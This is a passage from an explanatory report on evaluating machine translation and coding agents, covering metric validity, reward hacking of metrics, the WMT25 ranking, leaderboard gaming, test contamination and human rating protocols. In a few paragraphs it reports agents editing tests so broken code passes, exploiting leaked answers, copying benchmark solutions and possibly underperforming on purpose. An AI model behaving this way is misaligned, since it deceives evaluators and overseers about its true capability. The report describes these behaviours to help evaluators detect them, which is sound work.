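Ordinary letters contain few such mistakes, so the hospital should also create some. It can take translations that the clinicians approved and make two versions of each, one with a harmless change of wording and one with a harmful change, such as a missing "not", a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg, or the name of another drug. The metric should score the harmful version lower. The two sentences about the drug are such a pair, and BLEU scores the harmful one 51.5 points higher. The hospital should report the results for each type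 of error separately, because a metric that penalizes every missing sentence but no wrong doses could still have a respectable average.

All this takes days of clinicians' time, and the hospital would have to repeat at least part of it when a new kind of system appears. For a one-off choice between two systems, it would be simpler to have the clinicians rate the translations without a metric.

### Cheap, repeatable and good enough

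Defenders of automatic metrics can reply that human evaluation is too slow for daily work, that people disagree with one another, and that a metric only needs to get the large differences right. The evidence supports the last point when the differences are clearest. In the 1,176 pairs where the judgments of Microsoft's raters were least in doubt, COMET agreed with the raters 99.2% of the time and BLEU 94.6%.

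A developer can see the difference between two systems' scores but has to infer the difference in quality. Mathur and colleagues found that when two systems were 3 to 5 BLEU points apart, people saw no significant difference in about a quarter of cases. Most papers at the time reported gains of 1 or 2 points, which corresponded to a real improvement only about half the time. The size of a convincing lead also depends on the language pair. On the WMT24 texts, 80% confidence that professional raters would find a significant difference required a lead of 1.4 BLEU points for Japanese to Chinese, 5.4 for English to German, and 11 for English to Spanish. These figures assume that both scores were computed with the same BLEU settings.

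Repeatability is an advantage, but it only removes random error. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent had its language-model judges score 651 translations ten times each. The scores for a translation typically varied by about 3 points, while those from ten human annotators varied by about 16. Yet the judges agreed with a panel of experts on which translation was better in only 59.9% of pairs, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator. The comparison also overstates the judges' advantage in repeatability, since one person rating a translation ten times would presumably vary less than ten different people do.

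Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show how misleading this consistency can be. They used a language-model judge's scores to calculate 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems. The intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the difference that human raters found on the full data. Scoring more passages would narrow the intervals further without bringing them closer to the human result.

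Their remedy is to have people rate a random sample of the passages and to score all of them with the metric. The estimate starts from the average difference in human ratings on the sample. It then adds λ × (the metric's difference on the unrated passages − its difference on the rated ones), where λ is a weight calculated from the data. Suppose that on 100 rated passages, system A leads by 2 points in the human ratings and by 5 on the metric. On 800 unrated passages, it leads by only 4 on the metric. The sample apparently overstated A's lead slightly, so with λ at 0.5 the estimate falls from 2 to 1.5.

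Any constant bias in the metric cancels out, because the formula uses only the change in its scores between the two groups. A useful metric makes it possible to reach the same precision with fewer human ratings. The share saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and metric differences, provided that the unrated passages far outnumber the rated ones. A correlation of 0.5 would save about a quarter of the ratings, and one of 0.2 only 4%. On six WMT datasets, the combined intervals were narrower than those from human ratings alone and contained the true difference close to 95% of the time. With very few ratings, the ordinary significance test can be overconfident, and Gao and colleagues offer a more cautious one for that case.

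This answers most of the objection about cost. A developer can still use a metric alone to discard obvious failures, then collect a few hundred ratings before claiming that one good system is better than another. A second metric is a poor substitute for those ratings. Mathur and colleagues compared five metrics and found that more than half of each metric's mistakes were common to all five.

### Code that passes its tests

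Developers often score AI coding agents, which write and edit software with little supervision, by running automated tests on the resulting code. Each test runs part of the program and checks whether it does what it should. The tests play the same role as a translation metric, and the software's maintainers can act as the human raters.

METR's 2025 paper *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* compared automated test results with reviewers' judgments of the same agent's work. The agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its work passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but the reviewers found nothing that could be merged into the projects as it stood. Working code often lacked adequate tests or documentation, or didn't meet the project's standards for formatting and quality. Eighteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and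 work that can't be merged immediately may still save a developer time. But the result shows that an agent's pass rate on tests can greatly overstate how often it finishes the job.

Newer benchmarks try to measure the second claim. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, launched *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026 to grade changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%, in Anthropic's comparison the following month. METR's zero therefore does not show what current agents can do, but the tasks are too different to measure progress by comparing the two figures. A benchmark like this also needs its own meta-evaluation, in which maintainers review a sample of the changes and say whether they agree with the grades.

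Tests of code are better evidence than BLEU in one respect, because they run the program. A pass shows that the program did the right thing in at least the cases tested, whereas BLEU never checks whether a sentence is true to its source. But tests, like BLEU, can penalize correct output. A test that expects a particular function name will reject a correct program that uses another, much as BLEU gives no credit to "brought the patient no relief".

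The right standard depends on the claim. A company that wants to replace some of its programmers' work needs to know what maintainers would accept. Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs to know whether the attack program breaks into the target machine in a realistic test. Attackers don't need tidy formatting or documentation, so judging the program by maintainers' standards could lead the assessor to underestimate the danger.

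## Detecting scores raised by optimising for the metric

A metric that matches people's ratings of existing systems may not match their ratings of new systems optimised for it. Developers keep changes that raise the score, whether those changes improve the translations or make the system do something the metric overrates. AI researchers call the second case reward hacking. Testing the metric on older systems won't reveal it, because their translations don't contain the new mistakes.

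### How developers optimise for a metric

Statistical systems scored each candidate translation with a weighted sum of measurements, such as how well its phrases matched the source and how natural they were in the target language. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, published in 2003, Franz Josef Och showed how to find the weights that gave the best BLEU score on a set of texts with reference translations. His method listed many candidates for each sentence and adjusted one weight at a time. The highest-scoring candidate for a sentence changes only at certain values of the weight, so the method could calculate BLEU for each range between those values and keep the best setting. Och tuned systems for several metrics, and on new texts the system tuned for a given metric usually scored best on it.

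Tuning a handful of weights gives developers little room to exploit a metric's flaws. They have more room when they generate many translations of the same text and keep the one with the highest score, which is called reranking. This is simple with a metric that needs no reference translation, and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding extends it to metrics that do. The program treats each candidate in turn as the reference, scores all the candidates against it, and keeps the candidate with the best average score. With 128 candidates, that takes 16,384 comparisons per text. Eleven of the 36 teams at WMT25 reported using MBR decoding.

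Developers can also use the metric as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a program adjusts the network to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Reranking can only choose among translations the system already produces, but this training changes what the system produces, so it can lead to kinds of mistakes that would never have appeared among 128 candidates.

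### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose a system produces 128 translations of a sentence. Their true quality averages 80 points with a standard deviation of 3, and the metric's errors have a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed and independent, the metric's scores have a standard deviation of 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². The highest of the 128 scores is on average about 2.6 standard deviations, or 13 points, above the mean, so the top translation's quality appears to be about 93.

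The winner's true quality averages only 84.7, because differences in quality account for 9/25 of the variance in the scores and therefore for 9/25 of its 13-point lead. The other 8.3 points are error. The table shows the gain that different evaluators would report for the winner, assuming all the metrics have errors of the same size.

| Evaluator | Average reported gain |
|---|---|
| The metric used to choose the winner | 13.0 |
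| A related metric, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first metric's | 8.8 |
| An unrelated metric | 4.7 |
| Human raters with no consistent bias | 4.7 |

A related metric is therefore falsely reassuring, because it shares some of the errors that helped the winner. Choosing by the average of four unrelated metrics would raise the true gain to about 6.5 points.

In this example, even selecting by the single metric gives a better result than an average candidate. A developer would instead compare the selected candidate with the system's ordinary output, which may already be better than most of the 128 candidates.

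### Metric bias under human ratings

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested whether people agree that translations chosen by a metric are better. The researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro produce 128 translations of each passage and used various metrics to choose among them. They compared the chosen translations with those from greedy decoding, in which the model produces one translation by always taking the most likely next word. The table shows average scores over 14 language pairs.

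| Evaluated with | Greedy translation | Translation chosen with MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 50.3 |
| BLEU, by sentence | 26.4 | 18.1 |

When raters marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, translations chosen with a single metric were generally no better than greedy ones. From Chinese to English, those chosen with MetricX were significantly worse. A developer could still easily take the higher scores from XCOMET and CometKiwi as independent confirmation, because neither metric was used to choose the translations.

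In one Chinese passage, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. XCOMET-XXL gave it a perfect score. CometKiwi and COMET22 scored it below the greedy translation, which had the facts right.

This helps explain why combining metrics worked. When Kovacs and colleagues ranked candidate translations by many metrics and chose the one with the best average rank, raters found the result significantly better than greedy translation. The study used only one translation model and one rater per translation. Some earlier studies, however, had found that people liked translations chosen with a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from fluency, and that language models now write fluently without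 much help.

The falls in chrF and BLEU do not prove that the translations got worse either, since both metrics also give good paraphrases lower scores. But the metrics disagree, which is a reason to have people judge the translations.

Some developers now use language models to choose among candidate translations. Wu and colleagues took sets of eight WMT25 translations from English into Russian and checked how often each method picked the one that people had rated highest. Five learned metrics picked it 11% to 17.5% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which compared the translations in pairs, picked it 36% of the time. Developers had already optimised many of the WMT25 systems for learned metrics, which may be one reason the metrics barely distinguished good translations from bad ones. The Amsterdam team used Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose its WMT26 translations,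 so a high score from a Gemini judge would be weak evidence that the team's entry is good.

### The automatic winner of WMT25

Shy-hunyuan-MT, Tencent's entry at WMT25, has only 7 billion parameters. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe its training reward as 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × a rating from the language model DeepSeek-V3. During training, the model wrote a group of translations for each text. The program subtracted the group's average from each translation's reward, divided the result by the group's standard deviation, and made translations with positive results more likely. The team then used the same reward to train a second model to combine five candidates into a final translation.

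The WMT25 organisers' automatic ranking, AutoRank, averaged the rescaled scores of five evaluators. Three were learned metrics (XCOMET-XL, CometKiwi-XL and MetricX). The other two were GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, prompted to rate translations by a method called GEMBA. None of these matched Tencent's reward exactly, but XCOMET-XL is a smaller version of a metric Tencent used, and Tencent had based its instructions to DeepSeek-V3 on GEMBA. Before the human results came out, the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* acknowledged that some teams had used GEMBA as a reward and that learned metrics tend to agree with one another.

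Shy-hunyuan-MT received the best AutoRank score, 1, in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri, where it received 11.5. The human scores, out of 100, were very different.

| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 80.8 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 76.2 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 68.0 |
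| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | 77.0 |
| Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 94.9 | 82.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, and finished in the top group in 14 of the 16 language pairs that people rated. But Shy-hunyuan-MT was good in many languages. It beat GPT-4.1 in Chinese, Czech and Russian, and came first in ten pairs in the category for openly released models with no more than 20 billion parameters. The metrics overstated its quality in those languages and did not show that it failed completely in Egyptian Arabic.

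Tencent publicised the automatic result. In the abstract of the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), published before the human results, it says that its models ranked first in 30 of 31 language pairs at WMT25, without mentioning that the ranking was automatic. Zheng and colleagues claim a perfect AutoRank in all 31, although their table shows 11.5 for Bhojpuri. The table also gives Shy-hunyuan-MT a chrF++ score of 40.6 for Bhojpuri, but the organisers' ranking lists 28.8 for that system and 40.6 for Gemini.

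### What went wrong in Egyptian Arabic

The automatic scores for Egyptian Arabic showed a warning sign before anyone rated the translations. Higher scores are better in every column of this table, which for MetricX means closer to zero.

| System | CometKiwi-XL | XCOMET-XL | MetricX | Command A as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
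| ONLINE-B | 0.627 | 0.288 | −7.1 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 78.4 | 84.1 | 77.0 |

All three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT well above Gemini and GPT-4.1, while both language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, scored it below them. GPT-4.1 may have been biased towards its own translations, but that would not explain why Command A also scored them higher. Averaging the five evaluators' scores hid this disagreement. The judges ranked the three systems in the right order, but they still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT about 75 points for translations that people considered almost worthless.

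Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the gap between its automatic and human rankings may come from training on XCOMET and DeepSeek's ratings. They point out that other systems whose developers used metrics in training or reranking also dropped in the human ranking. Nobody has shown that this training caused the score of 3.2. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian, and a metric that doesn't check the target language can easily miss that. The commercial service ONLINE-B and Cohere's small CommandR7B also scored below 4, even though the organisers collected those translations themselves and there is no evidence that either developer had optimised for these metrics.

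Cohere's two larger entries offer a better comparison, because one is a tuned version of the other. Command A scored 74.0 with human raters in Egyptian Arabic. CommandA-WMT, which Cohere had trained further for the contest and combined with MBR decoding, scored 34.6, but its AutoRank improved from 8.6 to 4.1. Excluding Maasai, where the ratings are unreliable, both versions have human scores in seven language pairs. AutoRank improved in all seven and the human score in five, including a rise from 76.4 to 82.6 in Czech. Tuning for the contest mostly helped, but AutoRank did not reveal the serious damage it did in Egyptian Arabic.

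This still doesn't isolate the effect of the metrics, because Cohere also changed the training data. To isolate it, a developer would have to train two copies of a model on the same texts, use the metric as a reward for only one, and have people rate both.

### The response at WMT26

The WMT25 organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate, so an error in the metrics could exclude a good system from human evaluation. IRB-MT, built on a 12-billion-parameter model, had a poor AutoRank of 11.1 in Egyptian Arabic. It was apparently included because the organisers reserved places for small open models. Raters gave it a score of 51.9 and placed it seventh, above Shy-hunyuan-MT and several other systems with much better automatic scores.

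WMT's published rules for 2026 removed the preliminary ranking and the selection by metric. The organisers planned to make the extra human ratings feasible through dynamic sampling, which adjusts what people rate as the results come in. They reserved the right to drop the worst large or closed systems if they received an extremely large number of entries. Machine Translate lists the organisers' report under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

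The announcement gives no reason for the changes, but the previous year's results are an obvious one. One drawback is that teams have to wait longer to learn how they did without the preliminary ranking, which the organisers had published to help them write their papers. Teams can still optimise for metrics, but this no longer helps them in the ranking unless people also like the translations.

### How to check a suspicious score

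A buyer should start by asking the developer what the system was optimised for. The answer should cover more than the training reward, since developers can also use metrics to filter training data, choose between versions of a model or rerank its output. Tencent, for example, used CometKiwi and GEMBA to filter its training texts, so neither metric gives an unbiased score for its models. If a developer won't answer, the buyer should assume the developer may have used any popular metric.

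The next step is to score the system with an unrelated metric, one that works differently and that the developer didn't use. Even a related metric can be informative. In the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report*, Tencent claims the best results for translation between Mandarin and four languages (Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian). Under XCOMET-XXL, which was part of the training reward, its main model scored 0.608 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.581. Under the related metric CometKiwi, Gemini led by 0.542 to 0.416. This leaves Tencent's claim without much support, though it doesn't prove that Gemini is better, because both metrics may be unreliable for these languages.

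Finally, people should rate a sample of the translations without knowing which system produced them. A random sample gives a fair estimate of average quality. Passages on which the metrics disagree are a good place to look for serious mistakes, but they are not typical and should be left out of the average. If the developer can supply the system from before the optimisation, raters should compare the two versions. The sample can be small when the suspected problem is large, as with Shy-hunyuan-MT, where one Egyptian reader could have found the problem in a dozen passages.

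### Chatbot leaderboards and cheating agents

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, rates AI models using people's votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues, several of them at Cohere, argued that some companies had an unfair advantage because they could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Singh's team counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

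The same problem arose with the 128 translations. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated version would on average score about 20 points above its true quality.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that its policy on private testing was public and open to all developers. It disputed some of the paper's figures and called the simulation of the advantage unrealistic. It also argued that a published model keeps collecting new votes, so any early luck fades. This is a good answer to the problem of luck, but it doesn't help if a company has found the version that best suits voters' tastes, because new voters will probably share those tastes.

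An experimental version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard in April 2025, but the version Meta released to the public came 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters. More votes would not have exposed the customisation. Experts would have had to check whether the answers were correct, and prospective users needed a rating for the version they could download.

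AI agents can raise their scores in a way that translation systems can't, because they can act during the evaluation. An agent asked to repair a program might change the tests so that the broken program passes. How much this inflates a benchmark score depends on how easy it is to cheat and whether the graders catch it. If some models cheat much more often than others, a ranking of agents could partly reflect their tendency to cheat.

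In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers might ask an agent to break into a server and retrieve a secret code. If the agent finds the code in a file the testers left behind by accident, its success is weak evidence that it can break into servers. Testers should keep the answers and the scoring program out of the agent's reach, and read the full record of a sample of its successes. They should also read some failures, because checking successes alone can only lower the score, and a low score may be wrong if a task was broken or the model deliberately underperformed.

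## Keeping test material out of the training data

Contamination is the presence of test material in a system's training data. It is often accidental, because developers collect training text from the web, where many test sets are also available. Human raters can catch a system that exploits a metric's flaws, but not one that has memorised the test, because the memorised translation is usually a professional's work and deserves a high score. A buyer can learn very little from that score about how the system handles other texts.

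### What can leak

WMT's 2023 test set included the German sentence "Diego Cocca wird neuer Nationaltrainer von Mexiko" with an English reference translation. If only the German is in the training data, perhaps because a news site published it, the system has been trained on the names and the topic but not on the reference translation. Organisers can hardly avoid this when they take their texts from the web.

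If the training data contains only the English reference translation, the system may be more likely to choose its wording, but nothing connects that wording to the German. If the data contains the German source paired with its translation, the system has been given the answer. Near-duplicates, such as a paraphrase or the same sentence in a third language, are the hardest to deal with because a search for exact matches will miss them.

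### Contaminating models on purpose

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, measured these effects by deliberately adding test items to training data. They first searched the training data for the test items and removed from the test any they found. They then trained clean language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), went back to copies saved partway through, and continued training those copies with WMT23 test items mixed in.

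They inserted 1, 10 or 100 copies of the sources alone, the references alone or the source-reference pairs. The table shows the average gain in BLEU points across 13 language pairs when they inserted the items 90% of the way through training.

| Copies | Parameters | Source only | Reference only | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 | 8 billion | −0.2 | −0.1 | +2.0 |
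| 10 | 1 billion | +0.1 | +0.4 | +3.4 |
| 10 | 8 billion | −0.2 | +0.5 | +8.0 |
| 100 | 1 billion | +0.1 | +0.6 | +5.2 |
| 100 | 8 billion | −0.3 | +1.1 | +14.6 |

A single copy of the pairs raised the larger model's score by 2 points, about the improvement that most translation papers used to report. MetricX scores improved as well, so switching to a learned metric doesn't solve the problem.

Good translations are also useful training material, so some of the gain could have come from better translation ability. To check, the team tested the same models on WMT24, which they had not inserted into the training data. With 100 copies of the inserted pairs, the larger model gained 16.6 points from English to German on WMT23 but only 2.1 on WMT24.

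Timing made a large difference. When the team inserted 100 copies 30% of the way through training, the larger model's German-to-English score jumped to about 70, then fell to about 40 by the end. When the team inserted them at 90%, the final score was 47.6, compared with 33.6 for the clean model. Spreading the copies evenly through training generally had the largest lasting effect, up to 30 points. This is the most realistic condition, since developers usually shuffle their training data.

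Keeping the sources and references in separate files is only a partial safeguard. When the team inserted both as unconnected texts, scores rose more than with references alone, though less than with pairs. In Wolof, Yoruba and Achinese, which the team had deliberately left out of the rest of the training data, the larger model scored below 2 BLEU even with 100 copies of the pairs. A leaked multilingual test could therefore exaggerate the gap between well-supported languages and the rest.

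Kocyigit and colleagues had the resources for only one run per condition, so the small differences in the source-only column mean little. They also tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. Pairs inflated the larger model's scores about 2.5 times as much as the smaller one's. That is a reason to worry about today's much bigger models, though the trend may not continue.

### Leaks between languages

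In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Bloomz, an open multilingual model whose developers had included the FLORES-200 test set in its training data. Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU on that test set when translating into eight languages, including Tamil and Malayalam. On two other collections of texts, its scores from English into Tamil, Malayalam and Odia were close to zero.

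FLORES-200 has the same sentences in every language, so a leak in one translation direction can affect others. To test this, Tan and colleagues trained a Llama model on FLORES pairs between English and ten other languages until it had memorised many of them. Its BLEU scores then rose by up to 16 points in most directions it had never trained on, such as French to Tamil. Its COMET scores mostly fell, probably because the training had damaged its translations of sentences it hadn't memorised.

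A model can produce a memorised answer even when the source is reworded. The team had Llama translate the Portuguese sentences into Vietnamese, then gave Bloomz these translations instead of the original Vietnamese. They overlapped only moderately with the originals (31 BLEU), yet Bloomz's Tamil output still scored 79.

Reference text on its own raised scores far less in the experiment by Kocyigit and colleagues. The likely explanation is that Bloomz had learned the Tamil sentences as translations, so another source sentence with the same meaning could lead the model to reproduce them.

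Tan and colleagues suggest checking for memorisation by replacing the names in a source sentence and seeing whether BLEU falls. When they replaced every name, Bloomz lost 10 to 20 points. But the uncontaminated Llama also lost about 10, because a correct translation with new names no longer matches the old reference. The difference between the two models is too small to be a reliable test by itself. Looking for the old names in the output would be more direct, since a system that writes a name missing from its source must have got it from somewhere else.

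### Translating hieroglyphs

Contamination can also happen when researchers split their own data into training and test sets. In 2024 a team reported 61.5 BLEU for translating Egyptian hieroglyphs into German, a remarkable score for a system with fewer than 19,000 usable training pairs. Toutou, Harb and Basta (*Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation*, 2026) ran the released model on the public test set and got 37.0. They found that 16 of the 50 German reference translations also appeared in the training data. They scored those 16 items separately for the released model and for four models they had trained themselves.

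| Model | All 50 items | 16 with the German in training | 34 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 37.0 | 60.3 | 30.9 |
| Retrained with the original script | 42.2 | 77.5 | 33.8 |
| M2M-100 Hybrid | 46.8 | 83.8 | 37.3 |
| M2M-100 Conservative | 47.3 | 77.9 | 39.2 |
| mBART-50 | 41.9 | 72.8 | 33.7 |

The last two columns differ by 29 to 47 points, but the repeated items raised the score for the whole test by only 6 to 10. The repeated items are short, and BLEU pools its counts over all the text, so they have less effect on the score. They don't explain the original 61.5, because the 37.0 already includes them. The files behind the 61.5 are no longer available, so the difference between those two scores remains unexplained.

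Toutou and colleagues also built a lookup program that copies a German sentence from the training data instead of translating. On the 16 repeated items, it scored 81.8 when it used the correct answer to choose the sentence, but 22.0 when it chose by comparing the hieroglyphs. So copying can earn a very high score, but only with a way to find the right sentence. The neural models often found it without access to the answer, so they were probably getting some information from the hieroglyphs.

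Thirteen of the 16 items are medical instructions, such as "Werde gekocht" ("Be boiled"), which appears 87 times in the training data. A system that recognises this phrase in a different papyrus has arguably translated it. The repeated items are also shorter, at 4.1 words on average against 5.8, and may be easier. Not all of the gap can therefore be attributed to memorisation.

Which score to use depends on the claim. A museum with a new medical papyrus will probably find the same stock phrases in it, so it could reasonably want them in the test. For a claim about unfamiliar sentences, the 34 other items are better evidence, but with so few items the confidence intervals are very wide. Nine of the 34 also still share at least 70% of their eight-character sequences with the training data.

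### Defences and their costs

Testing on new texts is the strongest general defence, and Kocmi and colleagues had a new set translated for WMT25. In 2026, WMT released the texts on 18 June and required translations by 2 July, which left little time for the texts to get into anyone's training data. Having new texts translated is expensive, and changing them every year makes it hard to compare scores between years.

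The protection ends when the organisers publish the test set. WMT recommends that developers use old test sets while building their systems, so a 2026 model's score on WMT23 is weak evidence. A new test can also contain old writing. The Japanese stories from 1938 and 1942 in WMT25 were already on a public website, but their Chinese translations were new, so this was probably a minor leak. Many language pairs at WMT26 had no human reference, which prevents models from memorising one but also rules out metrics that need one.

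A private test set can stay useful for longer, but outsiders can't inspect the items or recompute the results, so they have to trust whoever runs the test. The questions also aren't fully secret when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the testers must send them there.

Developers can search their training data for test items. Kocyigit and colleagues looked for shared sequences of eight tokens, extended each match as far as it would go, and flagged an item if the longest match covered more than 70% of its source or reference. They removed about 7% of the WMT23 items and 30% of the FLORES items they had planned to use. Most of the removed items matched in only the source or only the reference. Some that matched in both were stock sentences such as "For more information see our Privacy Policy" rather than copies of test items. A lower threshold would flag more of these sentences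 and a higher one would miss more altered copies, but no threshold would reliably catch a paraphrase.

Researchers who build a test from their own collection should keep whole documents out of training. They should also remove repeated translations, since the same German phrase can appear in the translations of many papyri. Toutou and colleagues removed every document that supplied a test item, but the score on the repeated items fell only from 77.9 to 73.3. They attribute the small drop to the eight German sentences that remained in other documents. However, they started from a model that had already been trained on the deleted documents, so the experiment doesn't show how well removal works when done from the start.

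Once someone has searched the training data for test items, reporting separate scores for clean and suspect items takes almost no extra work and lets readers choose the score that suits their purpose. The two groups may also differ in length, subject and difficulty, so a gap between their scores is a reason to investigate but doesn't measure contamination.

### Why a developer may be unable to prove absence

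A developer can confirm that a test item was in the training data by finding it there, but a search that finds no match doesn't rule it out. The search may miss copies that were translated, paraphrased or stored in another format, and it covers only the data the developer still has.

A team that adapts someone else's model usually can't search all of that model's training data for test material. At WMT25, seven teams started from Alibaba's Qwen models and six from EuroLLM. Sixteen teams reported using synthetic training data, much of which may come from models trained on the test material.

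Questioning the finished model also can't rule out exposure. A model that recites a reference translation word for word has almost certainly seen it, but exposure may slightly raise a model's score even if it can't recite the text. At most, a developer can honestly say something like "We searched these data for sequences of eight tokens and removed every match above 70%". Buyers can compare the model's results on the public test with its results on new texts of the same kind. A large drop on the new texts would suggest contamination, unless they are harder.

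### SWE-bench Verified

The same problem ended the usefulness of SWE-bench Verified, a leading test for AI coding agents. The test contains 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the repair, and passes if its changes satisfy two sets of hidden tests, one checking that the bug is fixed and the other that the rest of the program still works. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts filter an earlier benchmark, and used it to track coding progress under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February.

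OpenAI first audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the set. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name missing from the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

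The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, still well above the earlier error-rate estimate of 5–10% given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that solved every fair problem and none of those 82 would score about 84%. The best score had reached 80.9%, so little room was left for legitimate improvement.

OpenAI then looked for signs that models had seen the problems in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns, using prompts designed to draw out what they remembered. Each model reproduced parts of some problems or their solutions, and Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number. This is convincing evidence that all three had seen some of the material. But OpenAI published examples rather than a rate, and the examples don't show how many points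 each model gained from this exposure.

Flawed tests also give a larger advantage to models that remember the human repair. A programmer who has never seen the repair is unlikely to guess a function name that the problem doesn't mention, but a model that remembers the repair can supply it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled that a later version of the software had introduced the option the hidden tests required.

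WMT has an advantage here because its reference translations don't exist until the organisers commission them. The solutions in SWE-bench Verified were public before the benchmark existed, in projects that AI developers have good reasons to train on. An agent may also find the answer during the test, so Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the project's later history, which contains the human-written fix.

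In February OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its checks had found less contamination. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Models must have passed some of the broken tasks to reach 80.3%, which is possible partly because some tests accepted incomplete work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

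OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write for testing, and has called for more of them to be written in private. That would make the tasks less likely to end up in training data, and careful writers could avoid many of the mismatches between bug reports and tests. But if the tasks stay private, outsiders can't audit them as OpenAI audited these two benchmarks.

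## Using human judges and comparing systems with people

Even with new texts and clean training data, people have to judge how good a translation is. Their judgments depend on who they are, how much of the text they see and what they record. These factors matter most when a system is nearly as good as a professional translator, because the remaining differences are easy to miss.

### From rankings to marked errors

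WMT raters used to see several translations of a sentence and rank them. Raters agree with one another more when they rank translations than when they score them, but a ranking doesn't show how much better one translation is than another. In 2017 WMT switched to direct assessment, in which raters see one translation at a time and score it from 0 to 100. Some raters are stricter than others, so the organisers standardised the scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation.

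In direct assessment, raters can compare a translation with a reference or with the source text. Using a reference allows people who don't know the source language to take part, but it disadvantages good translations that differ from the reference. Using the source text avoids this problem and gives more reliable results, but it requires bilingual raters.

A score from 0 to 100 doesn't show what was wrong with the translation. MQM and ESA were designed to record that as well.

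| Protocol | What raters see | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Relative ranking | Several translations | Their order, with ties |
| Direct assessment | One translation | A score from 0 to 100 |
| MQM | One translation, in its document | Each error, with its type and severity |
| ESA | One translation, in its document | Each error and its severity, then a score |
| Contrastive ESA | Several translations, in their document | The same as for ESA |

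The usual version of MQM deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, with a few exceptions. ESA raters choose the score themselves, but they mark the errors first, which should make the score more reliable than a first impression.

Zouhar and colleagues tested the contrastive version on the ten Japanese translations described at the start. When professional translators saw one translation at a time, they took 78 seconds per passage, and two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average. When they saw three, they took 54 seconds and the average difference was 17 points. With four, they took longer than with three and agreed less.

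Seeing other translations also changed the scores. The weakest system averaged 58.0 when raters saw its translations alone and between 64.5 and 68.7 when they saw them beside others. The instructions described each score in the same words every time, so even a carefully worded scale doesn't make scores comparable between protocols.

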